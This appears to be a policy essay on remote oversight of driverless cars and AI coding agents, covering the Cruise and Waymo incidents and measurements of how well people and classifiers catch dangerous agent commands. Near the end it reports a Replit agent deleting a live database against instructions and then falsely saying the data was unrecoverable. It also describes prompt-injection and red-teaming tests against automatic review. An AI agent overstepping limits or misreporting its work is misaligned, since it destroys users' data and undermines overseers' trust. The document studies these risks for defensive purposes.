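Most of these rules rely on the car to protect people before a remote human can, by reaching a minimal risk condition, in which it is stopped. Wolf and colleagues call the movement that brings the car to this state a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The car must stop safely without further instructions when the link fails, the software reaches its limits, or a supervisor under German law deactivates the car.

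The Law Commission describes three levels of sophistication for a remotely driven car that loses its link:

- The car brakes along its current path. On a bend, this can take it into oncoming traffic.
- The car follows its lane while it brakes. It stays out of the oncoming lane, but another car may hit it from behind.
- The car drives on to a suitable stopping place and pulls in.

The first method is unsafe even at moderate speed. A car braking moderately from 30 mph needs about 18 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car that goes straight for that distance ends up about 1.6 metres to the side of the curve, which is enough for most cars to cross the line.

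Pulling in avoids the danger of a stopped car in traffic, and several people who responded to the Law Commission wanted regulators to require it. The German bill's reasons also favour stopping at the next suitable place over an emergency stop, depending on how serious the fault is. But a car that keeps moving has to perceive its surroundings correctly, and it may be stopping because its perception has failed. Wolf and colleagues assume in their framework that the vehicle always reaches a suitable condition safely, which a regulator can't assume because the manoeuvre can injure someone.

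Restarting the car after a stop carries a similar risk. Under Germany's operating ordinance, the technical supervisor must investigate why the car entered the minimal risk condition before allowing it to leave, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the car until the defect is fixed. A car that endangers traffic must leave the road at once, and the investigation follows later. The EU rules are looser because the car's own checks may be enough to confirm that the cause is gone.

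Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, amended the 2021 bill so that the car's occupants, as well as the supervisor, can deactivate the system. Occupants may notice smoke or a strange noise that the car doesn't report, but an empty car has no one aboard to do this.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after certain collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

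Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore directed the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

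Someone supervising remotely could hardly have rescued her once the car began to move. If its speed rose steadily to 7.7 mph over 20 feet, it moved for about 3.5 seconds. With a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, that person would have had 3.2 seconds to notice her, understand what was happening and send a command, all while the car was injuring her.

The better opportunity came while the car was standing still, when it could have waited for somebody to look at the camera images before moving again. Waiting would have blocked a lane and risked another collision, but the impact was a strong reason to doubt that the software had interpreted the scene correctly. A human check could also have added independent evidence, since a person might have recognised the legs that the software had failed to track.

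It isn't clear that the European rules would have required such a check. Germany's duty to investigate applies once the car is in the minimal risk condition, and the Cruise car was still pulling over to reach it. The EU rules prevent a car from resuming normal operation after an accident until the car's own check or a person confirms that it is safe. A manufacturer could argue that pulling over is not normal operation, and the car could also have passed its own check while still misclassifying the collision as a side impact. A rule requiring human approval for any movement after contact with a person or an unidentified object would close this gap, with exceptions for immediate dangers such as fire.

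After the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Its first report had left out the dragging. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses such behaviour by making it a crime for authorised companies and licensed operators to withhold relevant safety information from regulators.

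### Who takes the blame

The Cruise case supports the argument for holding the company responsible. Cruise had written the rule that made the car pull over, and it recalled 950 cars to change the software. No remote worker could have fixed the fault across the fleet. The company also decides the staffing, as a drone company does, and liability gives it a reason to do that well. Victims benefit too, because they can claim compensation without first finding out which employee or component was at fault.

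The objection is that a law can make the company responsible for a car's design and still leave an employee exposed to prosecution. In an earlier case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was looking away from the road. The NTSB blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for its weak safety culture and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

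Vasquez's job was to watch the road from inside the car and intervene at once when needed. Someone doing the same job from a control room would count as a driver under the Law Commission's test. The Law Commission found that the individual driver is mainly accountable even when the organisation is at fault. It recommended a new defence so that remote drivers would not be prosecuted for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment.

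That defence would help with sudden technical failures, but less when the job makes lapses of attention likely. A prosecutor can argue that the driver could have stayed awake and watched the screen, even though decades of research show that people miss more signals during long, uneventful watches. Employers should therefore have to show that people can do the job as designed, with breaks and tests that measure how often staff notice rare faults. Without such evidence, much of the blame for a missed signal belongs to the employer.

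Civil and criminal liability can also fall on different parties. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper who delegates the job of technical supervisor is normally liable in civil law for that supervisor's fault. But German criminal law applies only to individuals, although authorities can fine companies. By requiring the supervisor to be a natural person, the government made the duties clearer and gave prosecutors an obvious person to investigate.

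German law handles this risk differently for the two roles. The remote driver bears a driver's full liability, which is reasonable because the remote driver has only one car, a wide view and a link with a limit on its delay. The technical supervisor has narrower duties and may have several cars, so it would be unfair to hold the supervisor to a driver's standard. The law mostly avoids this by requiring the car to handle sudden dangers itself and to send the supervisor enough data to make a decision.

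A supervisor who approved a manoeuvre that killed a pedestrian might need records to defend the decision. The Library of Congress lists the data German keepers must store, including the link's delay, the available bandwidth and the commands sent to the car. The list doesn't mention the images or the proposal shown to the supervisor. Without them, a court could establish that the supervisor pressed "approve" and when, but might be unable to tell whether the pedestrian was visible on the screen.

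## Waymo's remote assistants

The United States has no federal standards for the people who help driverless cars from a distance, so each company decides what they may do, how many to employ and what records to keep. In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about this work. Most described the work as modest. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the truck company's specialists to dispatchers, who give human truck drivers information but don't drive. Waymo's reply, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gives more figures than the others but omits those that would show how much its cars depend on people.

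### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars and wait for something to go wrong. The car's software starts each exchange, which Waymo describes roughly as follows:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when the software could proceed confidently.
2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free assistant who has qualified for that kind of task.
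3. The assistant looks at the scene and replies. On average, the whole exchange takes a matter of seconds.
4. The car uses the reply or rejects it, and the assistant returns to a general pool to wait for a request from any other car.

Waymo explained in 2024 that assistants see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of its surroundings, and can rewind the footage. Some requests, such as whether the car is clean, have little to do with driving. Others are factual questions about the road, such as which lane a row of cones closes. In the hardest cases, the assistant can propose a path. The software keeps control of the car while it waits for an answer, and Waymo writes that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant responds.

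Formally, the car always decides whether to follow a remote assistant's suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. This check works because the car can detect a cyclist without help. It works much less well for facts the car had to ask the assistant about.

A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police, passengers in difficulty and towing. Its members also have a tool to prompt a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, although Waymo wrote in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

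According to the NTSB, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car braked to a stop in its lane, and an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. That order of events is reassuring because the car in the Cruise crash dragged a woman while pulling over. But Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" an assistant's confirmation. An assistant might therefore check the camera images before the car moves again, but this is not guaranteed.

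### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February, half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Its fleet had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant on duty. The assistants share all the cars, and some cars are parked or charging at any given moment, so this ratio is not fan-out in the usual sense.

The ratio has probably changed since then. The fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. With 70 assistants, a fleet of that size would have 286 cars per assistant. Waymo expects to need less help per mile as its software improves, and to adjust its staffing accordingly.

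The February figures do put a ceiling on how much people were doing. Seventy assistants working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid trips a week, so even if the assistants never rested, they had

**11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds per trip**

If Waymo's numbers are right, they rule out the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars from an office. They don't show that help is rare, because 106 seconds is enough for three 30-second requests on every trip.

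### What the other companies allow

The companies' letters and later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's staff allow a partial comparison. Most of the delays below come from his office's summary of the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
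| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

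Tesla gives its staff by far the most power. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. If nothing else works, they can take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that a car stuck in a bad place would otherwise have to wait for a police officer or a field worker to move it. This is a fair argument, because a blocked junction is dangerous too, and at 10 mph a car covers only about 4.5 metres a second. But a person who steers and brakes needs a fast link much more than a person who answers questions, and Tesla did not disclose the delay on its link.

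May Mobility's staff approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's normal permissions, much like Germany's technical supervisors. The company records their screens, which would help a court establish what an assistant could see before approving a manoeuvre. May gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts with breaks.

None of the seven disclosed how often staff intervene. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests its software has become better at getting around obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

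### Delay in driving and in advice

Delay does most harm when the distant person steers and brakes. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, or about 3.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds that Waymo reports for its overseas centres. An emergency stop also includes the person's reaction and the journey of the command back to the car. Motional's staff do not drive, but its figures can illustrate the total. With one second to react, the car travels

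**(0.30 + 1.00 + 0.08) × 13.9 ≈ 19 metres**

before it begins to brake. A driver in the seat with the same reaction time would cover 14 metres. Both then need about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If an obstacle appears 28 metres ahead, the driver in the seat just manages to stop, while the remote driver hits it at about 30 km/h.

In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested how delay affected 28 people in a driving simulator. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make people drive worse. Varying the delay did not consistently make their driving even worse. Markey's office cites the experiment as evidence that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That claim goes a little beyond what the study can show, because it measured driving performance and workload in a simulator.

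The office then discusses the companies' one-way delays, which makes the links look better suited to driving than they are. A driver in a simulator notices the time between turning the wheel and seeing the result, which corresponds to a round trip. Waymo's estimated round trips of 300 and 500 milliseconds both exceed Germany's 200-millisecond limit for remote driving at ordinary speeds.

Software can compensate for part of the delay by showing on the screen where the car will be when a command arrives. This helps with steering, because the car's own movement is predictable, but much less with a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction.

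When a remote assistant advises a stopped car, the median network delays are probably a minor part of the problem, although Markey's office is right that nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Suppose an assistant takes five seconds to answer. Using a centre in the Philippines instead of one in Arizona adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. A pedestrian walking at normal speed moves 7 metres during the five seconds and less than 30 centimetres during the extra 0.2 seconds. Most of the delay comes from the time the assistant spends looking and thinking, so the car has to check the path again just before it moves, wherever the assistant works.

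However, cars do not always stop before they send a request, and on some roads they can't do so safely. At 65 mph a car covers 145 metres in five seconds, and if it slows down to wait for an answer, it becomes a hazard to the traffic behind. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. A car that doesn't recognise a closure has nothing to trigger a request for help, and one that recognises it late may not have time to send a request at freeway speed.

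### The wrong answer in Austin

The school-bus case of 12 January 2026 had none of these difficulties. The NTSB's preliminary account describes clear daylight and a dry road with a 35 mph limit. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth went by before the assistant wrongly answered "No" to the question about active signals. When the Waymo car drove on, the car behind followed it past the bus.

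The car's software had therefore done the right thing until it received help.

Markey's office asks whether a slow link had given the assistant outdated information. This seems unlikely. The stop arms were still out when the car drove away, so the assistant should have been able to see them even in a slightly old picture. The office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold local ones. The NTSB does not mention the assistant's licence, but the assistant was in Michigan, so a law keeping these jobs in the US would not have prevented the mistake.

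The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or noticed that other drivers were passing the bus. The assistant may also have rushed, because Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy.

The car's reliance on the answer is easier to criticise. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Waymo's cars are designed to reject a path that is unsafe in current conditions, but the path past the bus may well have been clear. It was dangerous because a child might step out, which is why the law requires drivers to wait. A check for obstacles therefore can't replace a correct answer about the signals.

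The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If an assistant wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits behind a parked bus for a while, but if the assistant wrongly answers "No", the car may hit a child. Even a very accurate pool of assistants will sometimes make the second mistake. If they answered 1,000 questions a week about buses with active signals and were right 99.5% of the time, they would still wrongly send five cars a week past those buses.

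Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm every "No", preferably without seeing the first answer. It could also have the car wait until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded. Both would cause some unnecessary delays. Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. Retraining may improve that assistant's answers, but it does not change how the software responds to a wrong "No".

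The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation in October 2025 after a report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, a month before the Austin case, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding.

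### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some cars requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo later wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and acknowledged that a spike in confirmation requests had caused a backlog. Some cars stood still while waiting for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

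In its letter to Markey two months later, Waymo described cars' requests for context, even when they could proceed without it, as "a helpful safety redundancy". That is true for one car at one junction, but during the power cut hundreds of such requests competed for the same assistants, and the extra caution helped cause the traffic jams. Waymo can move work to another centre if one fails, but this is little help when there are more requests than all the centres can handle.

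Waymo keeps its request rates secret, so the arithmetic needs assumed ones. If 3,000 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the requests keep 25 people busy:

**3,000 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25**

At five requests an hour, the number rises to 125. Seventy assistants would have enough spare time at the lower rate to handle requests that arrive together, but would be overwhelmed at the higher rate.

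The backlog would eventually stop growing, because cars waiting for an answer make no new requests. Seventy people can answer 8,400 requests an hour, enough for 1,680 moving cars making five each. Another 70 cars would be receiving help, and the remaining 1,250 would be queuing, for about nine minutes each time. The real power cut affected only one city's cars, and many cars resolve their own requests, so this estimate does not reconstruct what happened. But it shows how a fleet can go from having idle assistants to having over a thousand stationary cars when each car needs only two more minutes of help an hour.

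Better software could make such surges worse in one respect, because if cars need less help on ordinary days, Waymo can run a larger fleet with the same number of assistants. A power cut or an earthquake would then affect more cars, with no more people to help them. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives a target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Waymo should therefore staff for the worst hour, or make sure the cars can get through it without assistants.

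To limit a surge, Zoox says it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more of them or takes robotaxis out of service. Withdrawing robotaxis stops the fleet from taking on new work, but cars already in the affected streets still have to get out.

Waymo chose to reduce the requests. After the power cut, it said it was giving its cars information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Removing a human check helps only as far as the software can do the job. Crossing decisively makes sense at junctions where the four-way-stop rule works, but in an outage police officers often direct traffic by hand, and the car has to notice them. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 because of problems at hand-directed junctions and closed freeway lanes.

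If no remote assistant answers, what the car should do depends on why it requested help. At a junction where the traffic lights are out and no officer is in sight, it can follow the four-way-stop rule and go when its turn comes. Beside a school bus that may have its signals on, it should wait. Letting every car proceed after a fixed time would be dangerous near schools, while making every car wait for an answer would recreate the jams in San Francisco.

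### Markey's case and the companies' defence

Markey argues that cars that often need human help are less autonomous than the companies claim, and that the public can't judge how autonomous they are without knowing how often they need it. On 31 March 2026 he asked NHTSA to investigate. Markey (2026) calls the cars "complex, human-assisted driving systems". His office adds that if a car must pull over when it loses contact with its assistants, this shows how much it relies on them.

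The companies argue that occasional advice is good design. They say it is safer for a car to request advice about a strange arrangement of cones than to proceed without it when uncertain, and that an assistant who only advises can't cause a crash by being slow. On this view, the car's ability to pull over without help shows that safety doesn't depend on the remote connection. Waymo also reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. Remote assistance was part of that system, so the record is evidence in favour of the whole arrangement, including the assistants.

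The companies are right to make the cars responsible for avoiding collisions and to use people for tasks such as interpreting cones. Calculations of the communication delay support this design, and a fleet that needed people to prevent collisions would be far more dangerous. But calling the assistants' role "advisory" means only that the car controls its own movement, and in Austin the advice determined what the car did. The power cut also showed that a fleet can avoid collisions without its assistants and still block streets.

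Waymo argues, correctly, that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because many requests concern minor matters or resolve themselves. A fleet that sends a request about a dirty seat on every trip relies on people less for safety than one that sends a request about a red light once a week. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would have addressed the objection, but Waymo withheld both figures as trade secrets.

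Competitors might learn something from such data, but NHTSA could collect it in confidence. The most useful figures would be how often answers change what a car does, how often those answers are wrong, and how long the slowest replies take during a surge. In an outside audit in 2025, the certification firm TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's training and whether its assistants were only assisting. Waymo mentions no error rate from the audit.

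### The bills in Congress

Along with its findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill covering assistants' location and qualifications, link delays and reporting. Donnelly's *remote assistance operators* describes legislation proposed after the investigation. It would require assistants to work in the United States and hold a local driving licence, and would limit how many vehicles each can oversee.

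The licence requirement has some merit, since traffic rules differ between countries and an assistant may have to recognise an unfamiliar one in seconds. But Waymo already trains its overseas staff on local road rules, and a test on the situations assistants face would be more relevant than a general driving test. An assistant's location affects security and which country's laws apply more than it affects the quality of their answers.

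A limit on vehicles per assistant would give fleets some spare capacity but, like China's one-to-three ratio, would not account for how often the cars need help. A limit on how long a car may block a road while it waits for an answer would address the problem in San Francisco more directly. Companies could meet this limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road.

Other proposals address some of the same issues. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants for driverless commercial vehicles to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora's specialists are already based there. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, and ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)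 reports that the city's leaders support it. They had reasons besides the power cut, since driverless cars were also involved in traffic jams on 4 July, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026).

Markey and Mullin proposed the AV Safety Data Act before the investigation began. It would make companies report their mileage and every unplanned stop. Those reports would show how often cars stop where they shouldn't, including on days when too few people are available to help, but not how often assistants answer questions.

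## People supervising AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language-model system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and asks a person only at some points. Its supervisor may sit at the same computer but is still distant in the way the Patriot crews were, because the supervisor knows the agent's work mainly as text on a screen. Waymo treats how often its cars request help as a trade secret, but Anthropic has published comparable figures for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

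A programmer gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. Office agents do similar work with email, spreadsheets and websites. People can supervise both kinds of agent in several ways, and often use more than one in a session.

| Form of supervision | What the person does | If the person is silent |
|---|---|---|
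| Plan approval | Reads the proposed steps before work starts | The agent waits |
| Permission prompts | Approves or refuses each action | The agent waits |
| Automatic review | Sets limits, while software checks each action | Actions that pass the check go ahead |
| Interruption | Watches and stops the agent if necessary | The agent carries on |
| Review of finished work | Accepts, corrects or rejects the result | The result waits, but any outside effects have already happened |

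OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent, used websites on a person's behalf. It requested confirmation before important steps such as a purchase, and it paused on sensitive sites such as email if the user stopped watching.

Many developers run several agents at once and switch between them as each one finishes or needs an answer. The robotaxi company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and has code changes ready to review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

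### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code originally requested approval for every command and file change, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Many users turned these requests off as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5% for beginners.

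These users were still supervising, but they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is roughly the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The interruption rate doesn't measure how much trouble they missed.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, but the agent, like a Waymo car, can ask for help only when it detects that it is uncertain.

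### How many dangerous commands people catch

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. If 97% of the commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To measure attention, researchers have to slip in a command that a careful person would refuse.

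Anthropic tested whether people supervising an AI agent would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop resembles the vigilance decrement among Mackworth's radar watchers, although the testers had to respond to every prompt.

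Ordinary users may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many, they would still approve more than half.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some rejections of plans must reflect taste rather than danger. Still, a plan describes the user's own project in ordinary language, while a prompt may contain one line of code whose effect depends on everything before it. Reviewing plans is closer to the swarm commander's job at Fort Campbell. People probably supervise best when they have few decisions to make and understand what is at stake.

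Supervisors can also misjudge how much an agent is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Agents have since improved enough that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to measure how supervision is going instead of asking supervisors.

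### Should software do the approving?

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps.

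The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the trial, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

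Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. If people prefer manual approval for risky work, the comparison will make it look worse than it is.

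Two outside firms attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of its 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and they succeeded against recent Claude models only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about automatic review.

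The results for OpenAI's Codex agent are better evidence that such a check helps. In the same tests, 19% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access, and just under 6% when its automatic review was on. OpenAI has since updated that feature, so the current figure may be different.

Anthropic argues that automatic review should replace most prompts, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would let 11% of dangerous commands through. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous commands agents attempt. If a company's agents attempted 1,000 a year, 110 would get past the classifier, and 864 would get past reviewers like the testers.

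The more serious criticism comes from Hightower (2026), who writes about engineering the software around AI agents and objects that the developer leaves the loop while most teams leave their other safeguards unchanged. Someone who approves every command, even carelessly, has a rough idea of what the agent is doing, while someone who returns after three hours in auto mode may have none. But the trial gives little reason to bring the prompts back. Hightower's criticism is a better reason for teams to add backups, restricted accounts and tests when they stop relying on prompts.

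Anthropic's comparison also favors the classifier because the people in it face a large number of prompts. People might do much better if they saw only the commands that the classifier flagged. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, a person would then see about 109, of which nine would be dangerous. That is one in 12 instead of one in 1,000, and people find common targets more reliably than rare ones. The trial did not test this arrangement, so it does not show how many of the nine people would catch.

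### Reading time

Link delay accounts for almost none of the time it takes to supervise an AI agent. Supervisors spend most of that time reading, and the agent can act faster than anyone can read.

Suppose an agent performs an action every six seconds, and a person needs 15 seconds to read and judge each one. If the agent waits for approval, the person can keep up, but the work takes more than twice as long. If it doesn't wait, after 45 minutes the agent will have performed 450 actions and the person will have read 180, so the person will be judging an action that ran 27 minutes earlier. If an action takes effect at once, such as sending a message, the person has no time to intervene unless something holds it back first.

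The tasks are also getting longer. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, but people's reading speed does not increase.

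As Anthropic points out, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. An agent may therefore finish in an afternoon what would take a person more than three working days, and the supervisor receives all of it at once. The agent fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so the supervisor also has to work out whether it succeeded.

These figures don't transfer directly to office work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the times it gives for humans to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are much shorter for tasks at OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon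 and 41 times as long as Google's. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the group's standard for employees.

The supervisor's job is harder whichever side of this dispute is right. If METR's tasks are representative, there is far more work to review, and if agents do better on those tasks than on real work, the output to be reviewed contains more mistakes.

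Fan-out depends on the same reading time. Assume that an agent works alone for 20 minutes, and that its supervisor then needs five minutes to check the result and give new instructions. The standard formula gives

**fan-out = 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5**

or about three agents if the person should be busy no more than 70% of the time. Now let a better agent work alone for eight hours. If checking still takes five minutes, the fan-out rises to 97. But eight hours of an agent's work takes longer to check, and if checking time grows in proportion, it becomes two hours:

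**fan-out = 480 ÷ 120 + 1 = 5**

Longer tasks let one person supervise more agents only if the time spent checking grows more slowly than the length of the task. Good automated tests can slow that growth, and so can an agent that makes small, separate changes. Supervisors can also save time by not reading the work, and a manager who looks only at the number of agents per person can't tell whether they are doing so.

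Companies already have more code to check. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more finished code changes. Each change gets less attention unless reviewers spend about 25% more time or changes become easier to check.

### What can be paused and what can't be undone

Most software work can stop at any moment without harm, which is an agent's biggest advantage over a drone or a moving car. A half-edited file doesn't change while the agent waits, and programmers can restore earlier versions. A supervisor can therefore take hours to answer most requests, and one person can safely leave many agents waiting.

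Agents can send emails, make payments, publish secrets and delete data that nobody has backed up. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, about 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that performs 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average, although such actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

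In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Replit responded by separating its agents' development databases from live ones, which protects live data better than an instruction because it doesn't rely on the agent's obedience.

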